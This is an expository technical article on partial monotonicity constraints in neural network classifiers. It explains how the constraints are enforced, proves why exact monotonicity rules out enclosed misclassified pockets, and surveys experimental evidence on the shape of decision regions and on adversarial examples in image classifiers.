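# Partial monotonicity in neural classifiers: how it is enforced, and whether it removes misclassified pockets

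## Monotone features, classifiers and misclassified pockets

A classifier is partially monotone when raising any of a chosen set of inputs can never lower its score. For example, a bank may want an applicant's estimated risk of default never to fall as missed payments rise, while leaving the effect of age or region open. According to Wurm's *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), regulation imposes such constraints in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support. Some methods of imposing them on a neural network guarantee monotonicity, while others only encourage it. Such constraints may also remove misclassified pockets, which are small areas of input where a network gives the wrong answer although it gives the right one everywhere around them.

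### Scores, thresholds and errors

A feedforward neural network takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), called features, and passes them through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed function (the activation). A common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples.

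A binary classifier computes a single score f(x) and predicts the positive class when the score is at or above a threshold t. The inputs with f(x) ≥ t form the positive decision region, the rest form the negative one, and the decision boundary separates the two. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, both go to the spam folder, but with a threshold of 0.95, only the first does. A legitimate email in the spam folder is a false positive, and spam in the inbox is a false negative. Raising the threshold can remove false positives and add false negatives, but never the reverse.

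The decision boundary is where the network's predicted label changes, while the true class boundary is where the correct label changes, regardless of how any network is trained. Errors occur in the regions where the predicted and correct labels differ.

### Partial monotonicity

Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, trained a small neural network on records of American law students to predict whether a student would pass the bar exam. Its two features were undergraduate grade point average (GPA) and score on the law-school admission test (LSAT). Among students with an LSAT of 15 on the dataset's scale, the network gave a higher predicted score to a GPA of 2.7 than to a GPA of 3.5. Among students with a GPA of 2.5, it gave a higher predicted score to an LSAT of 10 than to an LSAT of 15. If a school used the predicted score to guide admissions,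 most people would expect it never to fall when grades rise and everything else stays the same.

The 19,064 training examples were clustered, and Wang and Gupta suspect that the network overfitted where data were sparse. The fault was not apparent from test accuracy, which was 94.89% for the network and 94.97% for a simpler model that they constrained to be monotone in both features.

The formal definition runs as follows. Let S be the set of monotone features, and call the others free features. The score f is partially monotone in S if

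f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every i in S and x′ₖ = xₖ for every k outside S.

If S contains every feature, f is fully monotone. A feature that should lower the score, such as the distance to a recommended coffee shop, fits the same definition once its sign is reversed. The inequality is not strict, so the score may stay flat as grades rise. The definition also sets no order between the scores of two applicants if one has better grades and the other has a better test result, or if they differ in a free feature.

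A differentiable f satisfies the condition exactly when ∂f/∂xᵢ ≥ 0 at every x, for every i in S. A ReLU network is not differentiable at its kinks, but it is continuous and piecewise linear, so it is enough that these derivatives are nonnegative on each linear piece.

Most of the difficulty comes from requiring monotonicity at every x. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with 4 of the 13 features treated as monotone. When each of the four was varied alone in one person's record, the score never decreased as the feature increased. Yet another input, no higher than that record in any of the four features and identical in the rest, received a higher score. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) notes that a violation involving several features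 together exists only if some single feature violates monotonicity on its own. The COMPAS example is consistent with this because the single-feature violation may occur at different values of the other features from those in the record. Checking one feature at a time is therefore enough only if the check covers every setting of the other features.

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) defines a monotone classifier, for yes-or-no features, as one whose positive cases stay positive when some features switch from 0 to 1. A monotone score gives a monotone classifier at any threshold t, since f(x′) ≥ f(x) ≥ t. But a classifier can be monotone at a given threshold even if its score is not, because the score can dip and recover while staying above t, which changes no decision. The law-school network violates monotonicity by scoring the applicant with the 2.7 above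 the one with the 3.5, but this causes a misclassification only if the dip crosses the threshold and the applicant with the 3.5 would in fact have passed.

### Pockets and open error regions

A pocket is a misclassified region surrounded by correctly classified points of the same true class. An open error region is one that reaches the true class boundary or the edge of the input domain.

A made-up classifier with one feature shows both. Let g be a GPA between 0 and 4, suppose that students with g ≥ 2.0 really do pass, and let the network compute

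f(g) = ReLU(g) − 2·ReLU(g − 2.7) + 2·ReLU(g − 3.5), with threshold t = 2.2.

The score rises to 2.7 at g = 2.7, falls to 1.9 at g = 3.5, then rises to 2.4 at g = 4. It is below the threshold for g under 2.2 and for g between 3.2 and 3.8. Students between 2.0 and 2.2 are false negatives, and their interval is an open error region because it touches the true boundary at 2.0. Students between 3.2 and 3.8 are also false negatives, but their interval is a pocket because the network correctly classifies the students just below and just above it, who belong to the same true class as those inside it. If the score had kept falling to the end of the scale, this error region would have reached the edge of the domain and been open.

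Suppose the two features are GPA and LSAT, plotted on two axes. A pocket is a region where the network rejects students who would pass, surrounded on all sides by correct acceptances. An open error region may instead be a strip along the true boundary between students who would pass and those who would not, where the network's boundary is slightly off, or a region that extends inward from the edge of the plot.

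A hole in a decision region is correct, and not a misclassified pocket, if the true class inside it differs from the class around it. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) illustrates decision regions with holes and detached parts, and suggests that a hole may reflect the inherent difficulty of a problem.

It is also harder to show that an error is enclosed when there are more features, because an error that looks like an island on a flat slice may connect to the outside through a dimension that the slice omits. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. Its boundary was close to ideal on a slice through random directions, but on a slice through two of its worst errors, the network misclassified the outer sphere's entire cross-section. Researchers disagree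 about whether trained networks contain enclosed pockets.

If a classifier has small misclassified pockets, ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding them. A random test set of 20,000 inputs has about a 98% chance of missing a region that holds one in a million of the inputs the classifier will meet. Gilmer and colleagues tested their network on 20 million random points and saw no errors. They then searched by following the network's gradient along the surface of the inner sphere, which has radius 1, and found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points on it. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The data were synthetic, and the experiment did not test whether the errors were enclosed, but it shows that a network can make no errors on a large random test set and still have errors close to almost every test point.

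The errors a classifier makes in normal testing tend to lie near the true class boundary. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) trained an image classifier on 66 million drawings of curves to decide whether each curve crosses itself, a task for which a program can compute the correct label. Of the drawings it misclassified in normal testing, 53% lay within the smallest distance they measured from the true boundary, compared with 6% of drawings in general. When they deliberately altered pixels by amounts that are very hard to see, accuracy fell from 98.75% to 12.86%, and the new errors showed no tendency to lie near the boundary. A sizeable pocket must lie far from the true boundary, but distance alone does not establish one, because a distant error may still connect to the boundary by a winding route.

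*Defuse* (2021) describes a method that searches for misclassified regions. It reports that the regions found in a classifier of handwritten digits contained different kinds of error from those in the training data, but this comparison is based on only ten images.

Pockets also make it misleading to check a decision against similar cases. A reviewer who doubts the rejection of a student with a 3.5 might see that the classifier correctly accepts students with a 3.1 and a 3.9, and conclude that it is reliable in this range and that there must be a good reason for the rejection. Near the true boundary, the reviewer would expect mistakes and take more care.

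### Three strengths of enforcement

Ordinary training does not guarantee a monotone network. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) notes that the standard methods can return a non-monotone network even when the training data are perfectly monotone. Monotonicity therefore requires additional methods, which fall into three levels of strength.

A network is monotone by construction if every setting of its parameters gives a monotone function. The simplest way to ensure this is to allow only nonnegative weights and activation functions that never decrease, so raising an input can never lower a later value. The made-up classifier above breaks this rule with its weight of −2. Because the guarantee holds before training starts, a law school could tell applicants in advance that the model will never penalize higher grades, as Narayan and Zhao point out in *Adding common sense to machine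 learning with TensorFlow Lattice*. Monotonicity by construction also narrows the choice of functions, and *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) introduces a new architecture partly because networks of the simple nonnegative kind can have limited expressive power.

A certified monotone network is an ordinary network that has been proved monotone over a stated input domain after training. For ReLU networks, Liu and colleagues compute a lower bound on the relevant derivatives over a box of inputs. If the bound is not negative, the proof is complete. For smooth networks, *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) uses a limit L on how fast the derivative can change. If the derivative equals c > 0 at some point, it cannot turn negative within a distance c/L of that point, so a proof can cover the domain with such neighbourhoods.

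*Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) contrasts verification after training, which certifies one set of weights at a time, with architectures that restrict the class of functions from the outset. Further training therefore voids a certificate, and the certificate does not cover inputs outside its stated domain. Certification can also be slow. Wurm proves that checking a ReLU network for monotonicity is co-NP-complete, a result already known from work on rules extracted from networks. His proof turns a logical formula into a network that is monotone exactly when no assignment of truth values satisfies the formula. One pair of inputs that violates monotonicity is enough to refute it, and such a pair is quick to check, but no known method can quickly rule out all such pairs for every network. Wurm regards monotone architectures as a reasonable response,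 since they replace the hard check with a rule about the form of the network.

A soft constraint is a training penalty that discourages violations of monotonicity but does not exclude them. The penalty can increase with each negative derivative found at sampled inputs. *DIM* (2025) instead bases its penalty on departures from a fitted straight-line trend, for features that experts have picked. Soft constraints are appealing largely because they are easy to add to a network of any design. But a penalty of zero at the sampled points does not rule out violations between them, and Liu and colleagues had used this type of penalty to train the COMPAS network that contained the hidden violation. The proof that monotonicity excludes misclassified pockets requires exact monotonicity, which a soft constraint does not guarantee.

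### Where the knowledge comes from

None of these methods identifies which features are monotone. Someone has to decide, often from knowledge of the subject. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, give the example of credit scoring, where the probability of default should rise with the number of past-due payments. Narayan and Zhao describe a model that recommends coffee shops by distance. Without a constraint, it ranked shops 30 km away above shops 20 km away. The training data for distant shops were thin and probably noisy, but people could tell without more data that this ranking was unreasonable.

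In other cases the constraint comes from a fairness norm. Wang and Gupta defend the admission constraint by arguing that it is unfair to penalize merit, whatever pattern the records contain.

A factual assumption of monotonicity can be false. Medical risk, for example, is not monotone in body temperature, since fever and hypothermia are both dangerous. The assumption could fail even for grades. Wang and Gupta imagine a large university that gives every student a 2.7, in which case a bump in the score at 2.7 could reflect something real about those students. A false assumption makes some errors unavoidable, however much data the classifier learns from. Suppose that x′ is at least x in the monotone features and equal to it in the free ones, and that the correct label is positive for x and negative for x′. Every monotone classifier must then misclassify at least one of the two. Liu and colleagues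 therefore expect accuracy to improve only where the assumed pattern is consistent with the underlying truth.

A norm can be right even when it conflicts with the data. If past recruiters marked down older candidates, a model that is not allowed to penalize experience will disagree with their records, and its measured accuracy may drop for that reason alone. In Wang and Gupta's three experiments on real data, the constraints changed test accuracy very little.

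## What exact monotonicity rules out, worked on a two-feature classifier

A classifier whose score is exactly monotone in even one feature cannot have a misclassified pocket. The proof is short and is easiest to follow on a small classifier with a pocket planted in it. The same classifier helps show which errors can remain.

### A planted pocket

Let each input be a pair (x, z), with both features between 0 and 1, and let the correct label be positive exactly when x ≥ 0.5. One can think of x as a rescaled test result and z as a rescaled age, with age irrelevant to the outcome. The score x − 0.5, with a threshold of 0, would classify every input correctly. Now add a narrow bump centred on (0.2, 0.5):

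f(x, z) = x − 0.5 + 0.6·exp(−((x − 0.2)² + (z − 0.5)²)/0.005).

The bump adds 0.6 to the score at its centre and only 0.08 at a distance of 0.1. Along the line z = 0.5, the classifier behaves as follows.

| x | Score | Prediction | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.32 | negative | negative |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | positive | negative |
| 0.33 | −0.15 | negative | negative |
| 0.45 | −0.05 | negative | negative |
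| 0.60 | 0.10 | positive | positive |

The false positives fill a nearly circular patch that runs from about 0.15 to 0.27 in x and from about 0.44 to 0.56 in z. It covers about 1.1% of the square. The inputs around it in every direction are true negatives that the classifier gets right, so the patch is a pocket. (The tail of the bump also shifts the decision boundary away from x = 0.5, but by less than 10⁻⁸, which is too little to matter.)

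The score is not monotone in x, since it falls from 0.30 to −0.15 as x rises from 0.20 to 0.33.

### Why one monotone feature excludes pockets

If any other score that is exactly monotone in x also gives a positive prediction at (0.2, 0.5), the prediction stays positive as x rises with z fixed at 0.5, because the score cannot fall. The correct label is negative until x reaches 0.5, so every input from x = 0.2 up to that point is a false positive. These errors continue without a break to the true class boundary, so they form an open error region. To form a pocket, the prediction would have to turn negative again before x = 0.5, as it does for f at about x = 0.27.

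The general argument follows directly from the definitions and is not a published theorem about errors. Let the domain be a box, let feature i be monotone, and let p be a false positive. Suppose we raise feature i from its value at p to the top of its range, with the other features fixed. The score never falls, so the prediction stays positive along the whole path. If the correct label stays negative all the way, every input on the path is a false positive, and the error region is open because it reaches the edge of the domain. If the correct label turns positive at some point, every input before that point is a false positive, and the error region is open because it reaches the true class boundary.

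If we instead start at a false negative and lower feature i, the score never rises, so the prediction stays negative and the path cannot enter correctly classified positives. Every point on the path is a false negative until the path reaches the true class boundary or the bottom of the feature's range. For yes-or-no features, *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* describes monotone classifiers as keeping a negative prediction negative when a feature is lowered.

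The argument holds for true classes of any shape. The score need not be smooth, come from a neural network, or be monotone in the other features.

The closest published result is in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (Wang, Powell and colleagues, 2022), which proves that a network without negative weights cannot represent a class that forms a closed region. The proof takes a point inside the region and two points just outside it, one on each side along a single feature. The three points are in increasing order, so their scores must be too. But a closed region would require the outer two scores to fall on one side of the threshold and the middle one on the other. These networks are monotone in every feature, but the proof uses monotonicity only in that one feature. Wang and colleagues present the result as a limitation, because such a network cannot learn a closed region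 that really exists, but it is an advantage when the closed region is an error.

Another of their results, that neither class can consist of separate pieces, does require every feature to be monotone. If you start from any positive input and raise all its features, the path passes only through positive predictions and ends at the top corner of the box, so all positive inputs connect there. If only x is monotone, the positive region can still have separate pieces, such as one at low z and one at high z, as long as each extends to x = 1.

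Monotonicity has to be exact because a small dip is enough to create a pocket. Suppose a false positive scores 0.02 above the threshold. If the score falls by slightly more than 0.02 as x rises, the prediction turns negative and the error can be enclosed. A proof that the score never falls by more than 0.05 as x rises would still be useful, because it would rule out every false-positive pocket containing a score at least 0.05 above the threshold. This includes the planted pocket, which peaks at 0.30.

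### Errors enclosed in the free features

A monotone version of the planted classifier must either lose the error or extend it to the true boundary. The score x − 0.5 loses it. The following score extends it:

h(x, z) = x − 0.5 + 0.3·exp(−(z − 0.5)²/0.005).

The slope of h in x is 1 everywhere, so h is exactly monotone in x. It reaches the threshold at (0.2, 0.5), and its false positives form a band that widens from that point to x = 0.5.

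The band is open in the square, but someone who holds x fixed would not see that. At x = 0.3, the classifier predicts positive for z between about 0.455 and 0.545 and negative on either side, although every input with x = 0.3 is a true negative. It therefore wrongly accepts applicants in a narrow age range and correctly rejects slightly younger and older applicants with the same test result. This would mislead a reviewer who compares applicants with equal results in the same way a pocket would.

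Open error regions can also be as hard to find as pockets. Suppose x is monotone, ten free features range from 0 to 1, and an error occupies a tenth of each free feature's range. The error fills at most 10⁻¹⁰ of the domain, however far it extends in x, so random testing will almost certainly miss it. Monotonicity does narrow the search. In the two-feature example, every false positive implies others at the same z up to x = 0.5, so a tester can fix x just below 0.5 and vary only z. With ten free features, the tester would still have to vary all ten.

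The proof rules out even less when the monotone feature has only two values. A false positive with the value 1 is already at the top of the range, so it counts as reaching the edge of the domain, even though correctly classified inputs may surround it in every other feature.

*Monotonic classification* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that real problems usually have monotonicity constraints on only some features, leaving the others free. But its formal definition orders two inputs by their constrained features alone. Read literally, this is stricter than partial monotonicity. Two inputs with the same test result but different ages would each count as at least as high as the other, so they would have to receive the same label. This would prevent errors from being enclosed in the free features, but only because the classifier could not use those features at all.

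Even a fully monotone classifier can make errors that look enclosed among the inputs that occur. In *On Nonparametric Ordinal Classification with Monotonicity Constraints*, Kotłowski and Słowiński consider a square in which all inputs lie on the diagonal x₁ = 1 − x₂, so a gain in one feature always comes with an equal loss in the other. No input on this line is at least as high as another in both features, so monotonicity does not order their predictions. They use the example to show that a method relying on monotonicity alone can keep an error rate of 50% however much data it receives. It also follows that a fully monotone classifier can label the line in any pattern, including a short run of errors between correct predictions. Raising one feature from such an error leads off the line to inputs that never occur, so examining only real inputs cannot show that the error is open in the square.

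### A larger total error

Turning a pocket into an open region can increase the total error. If a monotone score keeps every false positive in the planted pocket, it must also classify every input between the pocket and x = 0.5 as positive. By direct calculation, this increases the misclassified area from 1.1% of the square to 4.0%. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* uses a monotone envelope to correct a trained network's output. Here, taking the maximum of f over lower x produces this larger error, while taking the minimum over higher x removes the pocket.

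With each additional monotone feature, a single error forces more inputs to be misclassified. If the score had to be monotone in both x and z, a false positive at (0.2, 0.5) would make every input with x between 0.2 and 0.5 and z above 0.5 a false positive, which is 15% of the square.

A monotone network can keep a pocket only by also misclassifying the negatives between it and the true boundary, which is a reason to expect training to remove some pockets. If the training set contains many correctly labelled negatives in that area, misclassifying them raises the training loss. If it contains few, the loss rises little. Wang and Gupta suspected that sparse data had caused the violations in their law-school network, so the constraint may be least reliable at removing errors where they are most likely to arise.

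### When the truth has an island

If the inputs around (0.2, 0.5) really are positive, f classifies them correctly and every monotone classifier makes errors. At each value of z where the island exists, a monotone classifier can either reject the island or accept everything in the gap between it and x = 0.5. Rejecting the island causes less error here, because the island is at most about 0.12 wide and the gap is at least 0.23. The smallest possible error is therefore the area of the island, 1.1% of the square. If the island were close enough to the true boundary, accepting the gap would cause less error.

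In *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations*, Tao (2025) studies the same minimum for a finite set of labelled points. The optimal monotone error, k*, is the fewest points a monotone classifier can misclassify. In a two-feature example, k* is 3. The best monotone classifier gets one positive and two negatives wrong, while a classifier that labels every point positive makes eight errors.

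When all the labels are known, a computer can find an optimal monotone classifier in time polynomial in the number of points and features. A modeller could use this to check how badly a fully monotone constraint fits a dataset before imposing it. But Tao proves that any algorithm that finds an optimal classifier with probability above 2/3 must look up a number of labels proportional to the dataset's size, even with a single feature.

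The check is much less informative for partial monotonicity. When the free features are continuous, hardly any two points in a dataset match in all of them, so the constraint applies to very few pairs and k* can be 0 even if the truth contains a large island. The modeller would have to group points with similar free features and decide how similar they must be.

### When the best possible classifier is monotone

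Labels are often partly random, so two applicants with identical records can have different outcomes. A few labels that violate monotonicity therefore do not show that the true classification has an island. For this reason, Kotłowski and Słowiński state the monotonicity assumption in terms of probabilities and ask when it makes the best possible classifier monotone.

Let p be the probability that an input with given features is truly positive. The Bayes classifier gives each input the prediction with the lowest expected cost, and no other classifier has a lower average cost. Suppose that a false positive costs a and a false negative costs b. The expected cost of predicting positive is (1 − p)a, and that of predicting negative is pb. Positive is therefore the better prediction when

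p ≥ a/(a + b).

The cutoff on p is 0.5 if both kinds of error count equally, and 0.8 if a false positive counts four times as much as a false negative. When p never falls as a monotone feature rises, an input that meets the cutoff still meets it after the feature increases, so the Bayes classifier is monotone however the two errors are weighted. Kotłowski and Słowiński allow any partial order on the inputs, so the result also covers partial monotonicity.

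If p does fall somewhere, the costs of false positives and false negatives determine whether the fall matters. Suppose that p rises to 0.7 as a feature increases, dips to 0.6 and then rises again. With equal costs, the cutoff is 1/2, so the best prediction stays positive through the dip. If false positives cost twice as much as false negatives, the cutoff is 2/3, and the best prediction turns negative during the dip. A monotone classifier would suit the first case but make avoidable errors in the second.

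With three or more ordered classes, such as low, medium and high risk, whether the best classifier is monotone can depend on how errors are weighted. This is true even under the assumption that, for every k, the probability of class k or higher never falls as the input rises. Kotłowski and Słowiński give an example with two inputs. For the lower input, the probabilities of classes 1, 2 and 3 are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. For the higher one, they are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The probability of class 2 or higher rises from 0.7 to 0.9, and that of class 3 stays at 0.4, so the assumption holds. But the most likely class drops from 3 to 2. If all errors count equally, the best classifier predicts the most likely class, so it is not monotone.

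They prove that the problem disappears if the cost is convex and depends only on how far, and in which direction, the prediction is from the correct class. Convex means that each further step away from the correct class adds at least as much cost as the step before. The absolute error, which is the number of classes between the prediction and the truth, meets both conditions. The median class minimizes the expected absolute error, and it is 2 for both inputs in the example. When there are only two classes, every cost meets both conditions.

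Kotłowski and Słowiński also tested how much assuming monotonicity helps when the assumption is true. They generated artificial data from monotone rules with five classes, changed some labels at random, and trained standard classifiers on 1,000 examples at a time. Before training, they replaced the labels with the closest monotone set of labels. At the highest noise level, this reduced the mean absolute error of a decision tree from 0.795 to 0.711 with four features, but only from 1.162 to 1.152 with ten. They attribute the smaller gain to there being few comparable pairs when there are many features. They did not look for pockets or constrain the classifiers themselves to be monotone, but their results show that monotonicity can correct random label errors and that the benefit shrinks as features are added.

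### Classifiers with one output per class

The exclusion proof applies to the quantity that decides the prediction. Many networks compute a number called a logit for each class and predict the class with the largest logit. In these networks, making every logit monotone does not make the prediction monotone.

Suppose a single feature x lies between 0 and 1, and the logits are x for class A and x + 0.1·sin(10x) for class B. The slope of the second logit is 1 + cos(10x), which is never negative, so both logits are monotone. B wins when sin(10x) is positive, which happens for x between 0 and 0.314. A then wins up to 0.628, B up to 0.942, and A again after that. If the correct class is B for every x below 0.9, the inputs between 0.314 and 0.628 form a misclassified pocket.

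With two classes, the remedy is to constrain the difference between the logits, which serves as the single score. If B's logit minus A's never falls as x rises, the prediction can change only from A to B. A simple way to ensure this is to make B's logit non-decreasing in x and A's non-increasing. With more classes, if B's logit minus each of the others never falls as x rises, then once the model predicts B, it keeps predicting B at higher values of x.

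*Input Invex Neural Network* (2021) describes a similar failure with convex functions. Even if each class's score is convex, choosing the class with the highest score can produce class regions made of disconnected pieces. The classifier's decision may therefore lack a property that every score has.

### Sensitivity to small changes

Monotonicity fixes the direction in which a score may move but doesn't limit how far it moves. Suppose a score is the sum of 10,000 independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is monotone in all of them. Its mean is 5,000 and its standard deviation is √(10,000/12), or about 28.9. If every feature rises by 0.01, the score rises by 100, which is about 3.5 standard deviations. (A few features are too close to 1 to rise by the full amount, but this lowers the total by only about 0.5.) An input that had an average score would then score higher than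 about 99.97% of unchanged inputs.

Such a small change has a large effect because there are so many features. If each of d features shifts by ε, the score moves by εd, while its standard deviation is only √(d/12), so the score moves by ε√(12d) standard deviations. With 100 features, the same shift of 0.01 would move the score by only 0.35 standard deviations.

If the change moves the score across the threshold without altering the correct label, the classifier misclassifies the new input. By the exclusion proof, that input lies in an open error region, so a classifier can have no pockets and still misclassify inputs very close to ones it classifies correctly.

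*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argues that neural networks are vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen input changes mainly because of their linear nature. The sum is both linear and monotone, so monotonicity does not remove that cause. Protection requires a separate limit on the slope of the score, called a Lipschitz bound. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) combines this bound with monotonicity in a single architecture.

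## Whether trained classifiers contain pockets: the measurements

The proof that exact monotonicity excludes pockets matters in practice only if ordinary training produces pockets. The evidence comes almost entirely from image classifiers, whose inputs have no obvious monotone features. Researchers have also mostly studied the shape of the regions where a network predicts each class, and seldom the shape of the regions it misclassifies.

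### The dispute over pockets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that an imperceptible change to a correctly classified image can make a network misclassify it. They call the altered images adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a numerical optimizer, which found an adversarial example for every image they tried.

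They described these examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely find. Their measurements support the claim that the examples are rare. One small network misclassified every training image of a handwritten digit after changes that averaged 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images.

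But rare errors need not be enclosed. Szegedy and colleagues also found adversarial examples for classifiers with no hidden layer, and for one of these classifiers the average change needed was only 0.062. Such a classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixels for each of the ten digits and predicts the digit with the largest sum, so at most nine flat surfaces bound each digit's region. Enclosing a region in a space of 784 pixels takes at least 785 flat surfaces, so every region extends to the edge of the pixel range. The classifier therefore cannot have a pocket, even though it makes errors very close to its training images.

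Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, later called it a myth that adversarial examples occur in small pockets. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, he writes that most arbitrary points in the input space are misclassified. One network that he and his colleagues tested labelled about 70% of random noise images as horses, with high confidence. He also describes following a straight line from a picture of a car in an adversarial direction, to ten times the size of the original change. Far from the data, the network's outputs changed almost linearly, so an error on such a line would tend to continue outward.

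The two claims are compatible, because Szegedy and colleagues described small random changes to a real image, while Goodfellow described arbitrary points, most of which look like noise. A noise image has no correct class, so the horse example shows that the region labelled "horse" is enormous, but it doesn't show whether errors on recognizable images form enclosed pockets.

### Paths from errors to ordinary images

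Suppose a network wrongly predicts class B for an image of class A. If the error lies in a pocket, every path from it to a correctly classified image of B passes through points where the network predicts another class. Finding a path along which the network always predicts B therefore rules out a pocket. Every point on that path is an error until the path leaves the true class A, so the error region is open, meaning that it reaches the boundary of A.

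*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) searched for paths of this kind to find out whether each predicted class forms a single connected region. The algorithm starts with the straight line between two images that have the same predicted label. If the midpoint has a different label, the algorithm makes the smallest change to it that restores the shared label. It then checks sampled points along the path, and if any have a different label, it repeats the procedure on each half.

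They applied this to CaffeNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They tested 1,000 pairs in each of three settings:

- two validation images with the same predicted label;
- a validation image, and an image of another class altered to receive the same label;
- a validation image, and an image of random noise altered to receive the same label.

The algorithm found a path for every pair. The most relevant pairs here are those with an altered image of another class, because these images are adversarial examples of the type that Szegedy and colleagues called pockets. For instance, the algorithm connected a picture of something else that the network misclassified as a puma to a validation image that the network also labelled a puma.

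This is the most direct evidence against pockets, but it has several gaps. The algorithm checked only sampled points, so a path could have briefly left the predicted class between them. Fawzi and colleagues chose the validation images by their predicted label, so some of those images may also have been misclassified. Most importantly, they tested only errors that an attack had found. Attacks usually follow the slope of the network's outputs, and a small pocket may affect that slope only nearby, as the bump in the planted classifier does. An attack could therefore miss small pockets and find broad regions instead.

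The predicted classes were connected but not convex. The straight line between two validation images stayed in their predicted class about 80% of the time, while mixtures of five or more images usually fell outside it.

### Networks too narrow for pockets

For some networks, the number of units in each layer is enough to settle the question. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that every predicted class forms one connected region if the following conditions hold:

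- the first hidden layer has no more units than there are input features, and no later hidden layer has more units than the one before it;
- every hidden layer's weight matrix has full rank, meaning that it loses no more information than its size requires;
- the activation function is continuous and strictly increasing, and its outputs cover all real numbers.

The leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive constant instead of replacing them with zero, meets the last condition, but the ordinary ReLU does not. With only one hidden layer, the activation function's outputs need not cover all real numbers, so the S-shaped sigmoid also qualifies.

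The proof works backwards from the output. In the last hidden layer, linear inequalities determine where a given class wins, so the winning region is convex and therefore connected. The proof then traces this region back one layer at a time, and under the stated conditions it stays connected at each step. It can become disconnected if a layer is wider than the one before it, because the layer's outputs then cover only a lower-dimensional surface within a larger space. A connected region of that space can meet the surface in several separate places, which correspond to separate regions of the input.

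Nguyen and colleagues confirmed that the width limit is tight. On a task with two features, a network with two hidden units learned connected regions, while one with three learned disconnected regions. *Topological properties of basins of attraction* (2020) gives an alternative proof that also allows activation functions with flat stretches, provided that each function's outputs cover all real numbers. This condition still excludes ReLU, and Nguyen and colleagues constructed a narrow ReLU network in which one class has two separate regions.

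*On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder, 2018) proves a weaker result that does cover ReLU. If no layer is wider than the input, a predicted class may have several separate regions, but each is unbounded. The theorem does not require full-rank weight matrices or layers that narrow steadily.

A classifier whose decision regions are all unbounded has no pockets, because a path from any error can stay within the predicted class until it reaches the true class boundary or the edge of the domain. A credit model with 20 features and at most 20 ReLU units in each layer therefore cannot contain a pocket, even if none of its features is monotone. The made-up GPA classifier has three hidden units for one feature, so it is wide enough to allow its pocket.

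Like monotonicity, limiting layers to the width of the input prevents a network from representing an island that really exists. Beise and colleagues trained ReLU networks to separate an inner sphere from an outer one in 2, 3, 8 and 20 dimensions. They trained 100 networks for each of 24 combinations of dimension, depth and width. None of the networks whose layers were only as wide as the input classified every test point correctly, but some with one more unit per layer did.

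The limit had less effect on real images. On three collections of handwritten characters and clothing, networks much narrower than the input still classified every training image correctly. Beise and colleagues did not compare test accuracy, so the experiment does not show whether narrow networks generalize as well as wide ones.

Connected regions can also cause errors. Nguyen and colleagues rotated one image of the digit 1 to create two classes. One class contained rotations of up to 5 degrees in either direction, and the other contained rotations of 15 to 20 degrees in either direction, so it had two separate parts. Their network was narrow enough for the theorem to apply, so the region it assigned to the wide-rotation class had to join the two parts. They found a path between the parts on which the network always predicted the wide-rotation class, although many of the images looked like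 members of the other class. These errors are therefore connected to both parts of the wide-rotation class.

### Filling loops within a predicted class

In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) extended the path experiment to loops. A connected region is simply connected if every loop in it is the border of some surface that also stays in the region. A disc is simply connected, but a ring is not, because any surface filling a loop around the hole must cross the hole.

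Their method starts with four images that have the same predicted label. It joins them into a loop with the path algorithm of Fawzi and colleagues, stretches a surface across the loop and divides it into four-sided patches. A patch passes if every point on a grid across it gets that label. It also passes, without a grid check, if its four corners get that label and differ by at most half a grey level, averaged over all pixels, on a scale of 0 to 255. The method splits a failing patch into four and moves any new interior corner with a different label back into the original predicted class. If any patch still fails after 14 rounds of splitting, the loop counts as unresolved.

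| Classifiers | Loops tested | Filled | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six trained ImageNet models | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Two trained CIFAR-100 networks | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Two adjusted random CIFAR-100 networks | 1,520 | 877 | 643 |

The ImageNet models included older convolutional networks and newer transformers. Each model had one loop for each of its 1,000 labels. Depending on the model, between 6.5% and 41.5% of the loops passed without any splitting, and none needed more than ten rounds of splitting. The networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, were about 68% accurate.

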